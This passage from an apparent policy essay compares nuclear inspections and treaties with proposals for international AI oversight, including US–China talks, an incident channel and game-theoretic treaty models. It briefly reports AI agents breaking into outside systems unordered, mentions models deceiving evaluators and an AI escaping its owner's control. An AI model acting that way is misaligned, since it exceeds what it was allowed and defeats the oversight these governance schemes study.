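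States also face some hard questions. *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review* (2019) finds that the recommendations states receive reflect their human rights performance. This counters the criticism that the review ignores abuses. The article does not claim that the recommendations lead to improvements, so it does not address the criticism that the review fails to stop abuses.

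Governments could set up a peer review of how they supervise frontier developers, perhaps through the UN's AI dialogue, and copy the human rights review's common calendar and equal treatment of states. The review would probably have weaker evidence to work with. Campaign groups can document a banned march without the government's help, but outsiders usually cannot see what happened during a training run unless the developer gives them access.

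Supporters of the UPR accept mild questions in order to have every state there. A harsher process might drive away the governments with the worst records, and the UPR is often the only time the UN discusses a particular country's human rights. Citizens can also hold their government to a recommendation it has publicly accepted. This is a reasonable trade while every state attends. If the United States misses the January session too, the Council will have kept the questions mild without getting universal attendance.

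## Nuclear inspections: duties the strongest states escaped

Unlike the UN's human rights review, which sends nobody to look inside prisons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants, and most countries have a legal duty to admit them. This is why some people want a similar agency for AI. But the states that already had nuclear weapons when governments wrote that duty exempted themselves from most of it.

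### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970, and nearly every country now belongs to it. It counts the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards, which check that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return they may share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

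The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered a list of civilian sites from which the IAEA may choose where to inspect, and has left its military sites off. President Johnson made the American offer in December 1967 in response to a complaint from West Germany, Japan and other countries with large nuclear industries. They feared that inspections would burden their companies and expose trade secrets while American competitors escaped both. The IAEA inspects few of the listed sites because its staff is limited and there is little point in proving that a state has not diverted civilian uranium to bombs if it may lawfully make them.

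Without the exemption, the treaty would probably not have existed, since neither Washington nor Moscow would have opened its weapons plants to inspectors. The treaty required very little of the five nuclear-weapon states and benefited them greatly, because fewer countries would become nuclear rivals. Even so, France and China did not join until 1992.

The exemption also made the treaty easier to reject. India called the treaty discriminatory, stayed out and built nuclear weapons. Pakistan and Israel never joined either. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they had lost patience with the five over disarmament. No nuclear-armed state has signed it.

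India later obtained one of the main benefits of membership without joining. From 1992, the leading exporters of nuclear technology generally made safeguards on all of a state's nuclear activities a condition of sale. In 2008 they made an exception for India, which put its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its military ones closed to inspectors. The United States wanted India as a partner and pressed the other exporters to agree.

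### How safeguards work

A state without nuclear weapons signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It declares its nuclear material, supplies the designs of its plants and reports changes in its stocks. Inspectors then measure the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits.

Nuclear material is accounted for much like a shop's stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should then hold 1,050 kg. If inspectors measure 1,046 kg, they must work out whether measurement error could explain the missing 4 kg. The IAEA's benchmark is the "significant quantity", roughly enough material that a state might be able to make a bomb. This is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, for highly enriched uranium, and 8 kg for plutonium.

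Stocktaking can reveal a theft of uranium because the stolen material is missing from the stock. Someone who steals an AI model by copying it leaves the original in place, so a stocktaking of models would not reveal the theft.

Routine inspections cover declared material at agreed points in declared plants. If the IAEA considers a state's information inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which can include other places. Inspectors still need the state's agreement to enter, but the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, can declare access essential and urgent and demand that the state grant it without delay.

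After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. This exposed the weakness of checking mainly what a state declares, so in 1997 the IAEA approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare, for example, its uranium mines and any manufacture of centrifuges, which enrich uranium. It must also admit inspectors to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Adoption is voluntary, so a government hiding a weapons programme can refuse the rules most likely to reveal it.

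If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's Board can find it in non-compliance, cut off technical assistance and report it to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The same five are the states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons. They can avoid most inspections themselves and also protect an ally from these sanctions.

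### North Korea: penalties that came after the bomb

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. Inspectors' samples from Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, suggested it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two places there where it might be hiding the waste.

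In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea replied that they were military sites. The IAEA's Board gave it a month to comply, but on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.

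The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. China, which could have vetoed sanctions, abstained even on this mild text. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA's Board cut off most technical assistance, and North Korea resigned from the IAEA, though not from the NPT. The United States considered bombing the nuclear site at Yongbyon. Instead, in October 1994, it promised North Korea fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on plutonium production, monitored on site by IAEA inspectors. The deal postponed the disputed inspection until the new reactors were well advanced. Nobody finished the reactors, and the inspection never took place.

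North Korea had therefore gained more by refusing than it had been offered for complying, which is a poor lesson for other governments. But the freeze stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which neither the Board nor the Council had managed to do. The IAEA has apparently not demanded a special inspection from any state since 1993, and this disuse has weakened the threat of one, as it did with the House of Commons' power to fine.

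In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again, claiming that it needed to give only one more day's notice because the rest of the notice period had run in 1993. The other NPT members have never formally decided whether it has left.

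The IAEA Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council a second time, and the Council only expressed concern. UN sanctions began in October 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon. China and Russia voted for them, and by 2017 they covered most of the country's exports. The sanctions made North Korea poorer but did not bring the inspectors back, and the country carried out five more nuclear tests. By 2006, readmitting inspectors would have meant giving up a working weapon, which made compliance a much larger concession than it had been in 1993.

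Russia has since weakened the sanctions too. In March 2024 it vetoed renewing the panel of experts that reported on breaches, which ended 14 years of UN monitoring (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

### Iran: access withdrawn in stages

Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, and unlike North Korea it has refused inspections without leaving. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. Iran applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, when the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions when it did not.

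Those sanctions, along with American and European restrictions on oil and banking, helped produce a deal in 2015. Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 per cent and accepted the Additional Protocol again in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States nevertheless left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. A party that cooperates in return for a benefit has less reason to continue once it loses that benefit.

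| When | What Iran did | What inspectors lost |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the rule on early design information | short-notice visits, access to centrifuge workshops, early warning of new plants |
| July 2025 | suspended cooperation by law | regular checks on its enriched uranium |
| November 2025 | ended an agreement on resuming inspections | an agreed procedure for returning to bombed sites |
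| November 2026 | refused access to those sites until the war ends for good | any prospect of an early return |

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not cooperated fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. Its director general, Grossi, said that Iran's law suspending cooperation did not change the country's duties under the treaty (UN News, 2025).

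Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how to restart inspections. Iran terminated the agreement after the IAEA Board passed another critical resolution on 20 November, but the resolution is a weak explanation for this. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* notes that Iran had already called the deal void and had taken no steps to carry it out.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war. Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in the preceding months Iran had provided no information about its other declared facilities and no access to them. Iran has declared 22 facilities in all. The IAEA does not know the exact location of one of them, a new enrichment plant at Isfahan.

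The most serious gap concerns 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, which inspectors have been unable to check since June 2025. It would need little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent typical of weapons. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) attributes a consistent estimate to the IAEA: up to ten weapons if Iran enriched the uranium further. If inspectors return, they will have to establish where every container has been in the meantime, and any shortfall could result from bombing, theft or diversion.

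### Sanctions that a veto could not stop

The negotiators of the 2015 deal foresaw that Russia or China might veto new sanctions, so they designed a process in which a veto would restore the old UN sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, those sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This process, called "snapback", resembles the American countdown to delisting, because the penalty takes effect unless someone acts to stop it.

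Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. A Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month extension also got four votes, with nine against (Global Issues, 2025, *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions*). The sanctions came back on 27 September.

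Snapback restored the sanctions but could not make anyone enforce them. Russia and China say the sanctions ended for good in October 2025. Security Council Report (2026) found that the Council committee meant to supervise them apparently held no meetings in the nine months to June 2026, though it considered 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze. China and Russia replied to each in writing that they did not consider themselves bound.

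Russia and China also rejected all eight candidates for a panel of experts on the sanctions, and on 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of its mandate. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* reports that the sanctions remain in force. They still freeze Iranian assets abroad and prohibit arms deals, but the UN has no experts to investigate who is breaking them. In the General Assembly, China defended its veto by blaming the United States for leaving the 2015 deal and for striking Iran twice during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

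Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the Board needed a second resolution to report its non-compliance finding to the Council. The Board did not pass one until 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding, by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight governments abstaining. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers it unlikely that the Council will act. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility". The Board had also referred Iran to the Council in 2006, and sanctions followed because China and Russia were then willing to vote for them.

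### Iran's case for refusing

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while it is under attack. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, also said on 15 November 2026 that the IAEA probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran can reasonably fear that an inspector's report on a damaged site would help somebody decide whether to bomb it again, even if the inspectors don't intend that. Iran can also expect less from cooperating now, because inspections did not protect its facilities, even though the IAEA's General Conference has declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates international law. One of the attackers, the United States, is exempt from full safeguards, and the other, Israel, never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

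These arguments do not apply to everything Iran has withheld. Iran could send the IAEA a written account of its uranium without admitting any inspectors. The bombing of June 2025 missed 13 of the 22 declared facilities. Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites from time to time afterwards, but in the months before June 2026 it opened only Bushehr. It had also begun restricting inspectors more than four years before the bombing. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the four Western governments that proposed the September resolution also cite Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors from the damaged sites.

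Iran probably keeps Bushehr open to inspectors because the plant runs on Russian fuel, and Russia would find it awkward to supply a reactor that the IAEA could not inspect. According to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran had worked constructively with the IAEA on equipment to check Bushehr's spent fuel before it moves to a new storage facility.

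Leaving the NPT would end the legal duty. Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* reports that in October an Iranian lawmaker said parliament would examine withdrawal, while the foreign ministry said Iran would observe the treaty as long as it was a member. By late November lawmakers had drafted and registered bills but were waiting for the leadership to decide, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Iran has already suffered sanctions and bombing, the penalties that might otherwise have deterred it from leaving. But leaving could still provoke another attack or embarrass Russia and China, which defend Iran as a member in dispute with the West. Staying also lets Iran bargain with the threat of withdrawal.

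The IAEA has meanwhile begun asking Iran for less. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* says that an IAEA report of 13 November urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access. At the Board's meeting the following week, Grossi said that Bushehr was the only place his inspectors had visited in the last quarter.

### New START: inspection between equals

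The United States and Russia did let each other inspect nuclear forces that the NPT exempts from inspection. Their New START treaty, in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, the ones ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. Ten of these inspections could be at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads, and eight at sites with only undeployed equipment. The two governments also exchanged data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed weapons.

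A joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, was supposed to meet at least twice a year to settle disputes in private. It had no judge and took no majority votes, so both sides had to agree on any solution.

The arrangement worked for nine years, and the two sides carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States wanted to resume in August 2022, six months after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out. Russia called off a meeting of the commission that November. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, though his government said it would keep to the limits on weapons.

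The treaty had no penalty for this. The United States could complain to the commission, but Russia had stopped attending. The United States could also leave the treaty, but that would have freed Russia from the limits as well. Instead, it withheld the same things from Russia. In 2023 it stopped sending its twice-yearly data, then most of its notifications, and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors. After that, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was keeping to the limits.

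Suppose that each government gains 50 a year from inspecting the other's bases and that opening its own does it 30 in harm. Both come out 20 ahead, so they have reason to keep to the agreement without outside enforcement. If a war raises the harm to Russia to 70, Russia does better to stop inspections, even knowing that the United States will close its bases in return. Under the treaty, the United States can withhold the 50 but cannot impose a heavier penalty. These numbers are invented, but Putin did give a reason of this kind when he said that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them. Iran has made a similar complaint about the IAEA.

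New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had already used the only extension it allowed, and no treaty replaced its limits or its inspections. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to readmit inspectors.

### What inspectors have achieved against resistance

Most IAEA inspections go smoothly. Grossi told the Security Council that in 2025 his inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, visited more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and reached conclusions about 179 states. This is good evidence that a standing duty can keep inspections routine in most of the world. It is weaker evidence about governments that want to resist, because most of the 179 have probably never tried to build a bomb. For states without the Additional Protocol, the conclusions cover only declared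 material.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It later gave inspectors its production records and access to former weapons sites, and they found no sign that it had kept any nuclear material. The government had already decided to give up its bombs and wanted to end the country's isolation, so it benefited from having outsiders confirm that it had disarmed. Iran also cooperated after 2015 once it had decided that sanctions relief made inspections worth accepting.

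Inspectors have often discovered that a government was hiding something, but they have been less successful at changing its mind. In North Korea, they found evidence of a false declaration within months of their first visit, more than thirteen years before the country's first nuclear test. The Security Council had plenty of time to act, but its permanent members disagreed about what to do, and the inspectors could not impose penalties themselves.

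## The US–China dialogue and proposals for an AI treaty

No worldwide body can send inspectors into a frontier AI developer. The United States and China host most of these developers, and each can veto any order from the UN Security Council, so each will accept foreign oversight of its AI only if it prefers that to the alternative. In 2026 the two governments began talks about AI. They have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, but neither has offered to let the other examine a model.

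### What the two governments have agreed

The AI talks began as part of a trade negotiation. On 20 September the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two teams discussed AI as well as trade.

Later that week President Trump received President Xi Jinping in Washington. A White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry described the same two steps but used the word AI, according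 to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Both presidents had rejected calls from American developers to slow AI down, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The agreement was therefore unlikely to limit what either country builds.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, though they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Exchanging test methods is useful, but it falls far short of testing each other's models. An American official could explain how to check whether a model helps people make biological weapons without revealing how any American model performed.

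Trump and Xi met again for an hour on 19 November at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

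Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they "didn't get into definitions".

| Subject | Who has confirmed it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | both governments, in writing | membership, agenda, calendar |
| Channel for AI incidents | both governments, in writing | what counts as an incident, who answers |
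| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent, as an expectation | which tests, and whether to share results |
| Human control of major military actions | Bessent, in an interview | which actions, and how anyone would check |

The last of these has a precedent. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers many more operations, but Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Another country would find it harder to verify who makes a decision inside a command post than to verify a limit on missiles.

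### Whether the dialogue has met

The two countries have held the dialogue once, by China's account. Its Commerce Ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This would explain why the White House referred to the "next" exchange when it announced the dialogue a few days later.

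It is unclear whether the second meeting took place. Taiwan's United Daily News gave its date as 27 November and said that He and Bessent had chaired the first. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin only that the exchange was due that month. Neither government seems to have announced by early December that the meeting had happened. The Shenzhen summit might count as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that it would advance the dialogue, but the presidents spoke for only an hour and covered subjects as varied as soybeans and Iran, which is a poor substitute for a technical meeting.

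The two governments have not published a calendar for the talks or a list of members. The officials publicly associated with the talks are responsible for trade and finance. They can bargain over tariffs and chips, but would need specialists from the testing institutes to discuss how a model deceives its evaluators. An earlier attempt shows how easily such talks can lapse. In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for what both called a first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second meeting before the Biden administration left office.

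Talks on farm trade have made more visible progress. The Board of Trade that Trump and Xi agreed to create in May first met on 13 November, by video, and its working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The working group announced no concrete agreement or date for its next meeting, but its task is known and it has publicly begun work.

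Putting AI inside the trade talks ties it to regular business that both governments want to continue, but it also means that a quarrel about trade could stop the discussion of AI. On 16 November Washington announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. The presidents met anyway. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a breakdown then would be a harder test for the AI discussion (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

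### What an incident channel needs

The channel addresses the danger that one government could mistake the actions of AI agents for a deliberate attack by the other. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems without anyone at the company ordering an attack. If American AI agents did this to a Chinese power grid, Beijing might reasonably suspect the US government. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

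Both governments want to avoid a war, so they have some reason to use the channel honestly even without a penalty for dishonesty. But a government can only share what it knows. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a US official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report until the company disclosed it. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules that make developers disclose incidents quickly. The United States has such rules in some states but not in federal law.

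The two governments also have to agree on what to report. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the September announcement didn't settle this or what kind of notice each would give. If the definition of a reportable incident is too broad, officials will receive too many trivial reports. If each government writes its own definition, it may exclude incidents that would embarrass it.

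The AI channel is also useful only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China had suspended several military channels the previous August to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In both cases Beijing withheld contact to show displeasure, so the AI channel may be least reliable in a crisis, when both sides would need it most.

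### The UN dialogue and the AI summits

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry repeated this position on 28 September and promised to continue the bilateral talks. The same week, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

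The UN already has a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Dialogue is open to all UN members, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. A state risks little by attending, because the Dialogue covers only civilian uses and its co-chairs summarise the discussion instead of asking governments to adopt binding decisions. When the Assembly voted in February 2026 to appoint the panel, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

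The AI summits, which Britain began in 2023, have attracted both powers more consistently.

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | signed | signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | signed | joined the ministers' session but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | attended but refused to sign | signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | signed | signed |

Britain also refused to sign in Paris, saying the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. None of these declarations is binding, so a signature is weak evidence of commitment. The refusals are slightly more informative, because a government that will not sign even a voluntary text about inclusive AI is unlikely to accept inspectors soon. The United States signed a year later in New Delhi, but its view of global governance had not changed.

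### A game between two states

Game theory can show when two states would keep an agreement that nobody can enforce. Suppose two states agree to test each other's most capable models and to hold back any that fail. Each year, each state either keeps the agreement or breaks it by training a model that it hides from the other's testers. The invented numbers below show what the first state gets in a year.

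| | Rival keeps the agreement | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep it** | 10 | −4 |
| **Break it** | 18 | 2 |

If the game lasted only one year, both players would break the agreement. Cheating raises a player's payoff from 10 to 18 if the rival complies, and from −4 to 2 if the rival also cheats. Both would therefore get 2, when they could have had 10 each by complying.

Repetition changes this, because each state can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement. Suppose that once either discovers a breach, both race for ever and get 2 a year. Let *d* be the value a government puts today on one point next year. A state keeps the agreement if

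10 / (1 − *d*) ≥ 18 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*)

The left side is the value of 10 points every year, and the right side is the value of 18 points now and 2 a year afterwards. The condition holds when *d* is at least 0.5. A government with *d* = 0.9 values honesty at 100 and cheating at 36. One with *d* = 0.4, perhaps because it expects to lose the next election, values honesty at about 17 and cheating at about 19, so it cheats.

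So far a breach has always come to light within a year. Now let *q* be the probability of discovering it in any year. With *d* = 0.9, the value of cheating, *V*, satisfies

*V* = 18 + 0.9 × [20*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*]

The 20 is what the cheater can expect from racing after discovery, and an undetected cheater can cheat again. Solving for *V* gives *V* = (18 + 18*q*) / (0.1 + 0.9*q*), which exceeds 100 only if *q* is below about 11 per cent. Fairly poor inspection can therefore sustain an agreement if both governments care about the long run, because cheating that goes unnoticed this year may still be discovered later.

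That second chance disappears if one undetected year gives the cheater a lead so large that its rival can never catch up or retaliate. If this lead is worth 18 points every year, cheating is worth 180 − 144*q*, and inspectors need at least a 56 per cent chance of discovering it in the first year to deter it.

| Chance of discovery in a year | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating without a decisive lead | Value of cheating with one |
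|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 36 | 36 |
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 65 |
| 50% | 100 | 49 | 108 |
| 5% | 100 | 130 | 173 |

Even these figures hold only if cheating is discovered in time to stop it. If a model can give its owner a decisive lead within weeks, annual checks will be too late. For this reason, treaty proposals usually include continuous monitoring, and an embedded evaluator would be more useful than a visiting one.

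A state that expects to win an open race may not want an agreement, because it could gain more by racing. But according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. Confidence can have both effects, since talking requires him to give up much less than accepting limits would.

The table also assumes that whoever cheats benefits from the hidden model. Some researchers think a sufficiently powerful AI would escape its owner's control and harm everybody. If that risk lowers the value of cheating on an honest rival from 18 to 8, honesty is the better choice as long as the other side is honest too. Each government would then need reassurance that its rival is honest more than it needed a threat. People disagree about AI treaties partly because they disagree about which of these games the two countries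 are playing, and a joint programme of safety testing might help settle that question.

### How many countries a treaty can hold

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) examines how many countries such an agreement can include. He calls a treaty stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

If ten identical countries could each spend 10 on a measure that gives all ten a benefit of 4, none would do it alone. Three countries acting together under a treaty would each spend 10 and receive 12, a gain of 2. If one left, the other two would each receive only 8 for their 10 and would stop, so the country that left would lose its gain of 2. Each member therefore stays. A fourth country would receive 12 for nothing outside the treaty, but only 16 − 10 = 6 by joining. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each country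 would gain 30 if all ten took part.

If the benefit to each country is instead only 1.2, a treaty needs nine members before their joint benefit covers the cost, and a treaty of nine is stable. But each member gains only 0.8, and would gain only 2 if all ten countries joined. Barrett found, using a more general model, that a self-enforcing treaty can have many members only when cooperation adds little to what they would get without it.

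This is less discouraging for AI than for climate change. Two states host most frontier developers, so a treaty between just those two could cover most of the danger. It would soon become insufficient if a developer could move to a third country, or if cheaper training allowed more countries to catch up.

Treaty drafters can change these incentives in several ways. One is a minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the clause required all ten countries in the first example, each would choose between gaining 30 and gaining nothing, so all would join. But the threat to abandon the treaty is hard to make credible, because if one country refused, the other nine could still gain 26 each by going ahead without it, and the refuser would expect them to do so. The clause can also give every required state a veto. The treaty banning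 all nuclear test explosions, which opened for signature in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. It is still not in force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

Limits on trade with outsiders are more powerful. In the first example, a country loses 6 by joining a treaty that would go ahead without it. Suppose every member refuses to trade with outsiders in the relevant goods, and an outsider loses 1 from each refusal. When five countries have joined, an outsider loses only 5 by staying out, so it still does better not to join. When seven have joined, it would lose 7 by staying out, so it joins. Each new member gives the remaining outsiders even more reason to follow, so the hard part is getting the first seven to join.

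American officials estimated in 1987 that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if other countries did nothing. Large economies therefore had reason to act first under the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty's trade ban made it expensive for smaller ones to stay out. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries' extra costs of switching, but only if they joined. Every country in the UN eventually did. An AI treaty could copy the trade ban and the fund, but first the United States or China would have to decide that the benefits of restraint outweighed the drawbacks.

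### Certified jurisdictions and trade rules

Robert Trager and colleagues apply the idea of a trade ban to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies, after checking that each state enforces the standards on its own developers. Member states would refuse to import goods whose production used AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and could refuse to export chips and other inputs to that jurisdiction. A developer that moved to a lax country to escape the standards would lose its customers in member states.

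The proposal has precedents in civil aviation and banking. The UN's aviation agency audits how states supervise their airlines, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail its own review. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks then treat those countries as risky, which can reduce investment in them.

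The other members would have to enforce the rules against the United States or China by closing their own markets. The European Union is the most likely to try, since its AI Act already imposes duties on companies that sell AI there. But shutting out every product made with American AI would hurt Europeans far more than banning one model. The international anti-money-laundering group has listed dozens of countries for weak controls but never the United States or China, despite finding serious gaps in both. That suggests an AI certifier would be lenient with the members whose departure would harm it most.

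Trager and his colleagues can reply that even an organisation that is lenient towards the strongest states would be valuable, because it would close off other places a developer might move to. They can add that the two powers would probably want a say in the standards their companies had to meet abroad. I find the first argument convincing and the second uncertain. The Trump administration has preferred to attack foreign rules from outside. Owen Larter, who was at Microsoft when he was a co-author, represented Google DeepMind at the British hearing and would not plainly endorse a compulsory framework.

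### Chips and models for members

Other proposals would reward states for joining. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggests that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with states that accept the same safeguards, and keep advanced chips from states that do not. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, which led to the IAEA.

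Advanced chips suit this purpose because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies machines that nobody else can build. The same countries could also reserve their most capable models for members. The June 2026 export restrictions on Anthropic showed that the US government can cut off foreign users quickly.

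This gives the United States and its allies real power over most of the world. But only governments such as those of Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan could enforce the scheme against the United States, and they would be very unlikely to cut off its chips because they rely on it for their defence. O'Keefe's scheme therefore depends on the US government voluntarily regulating its own developers.

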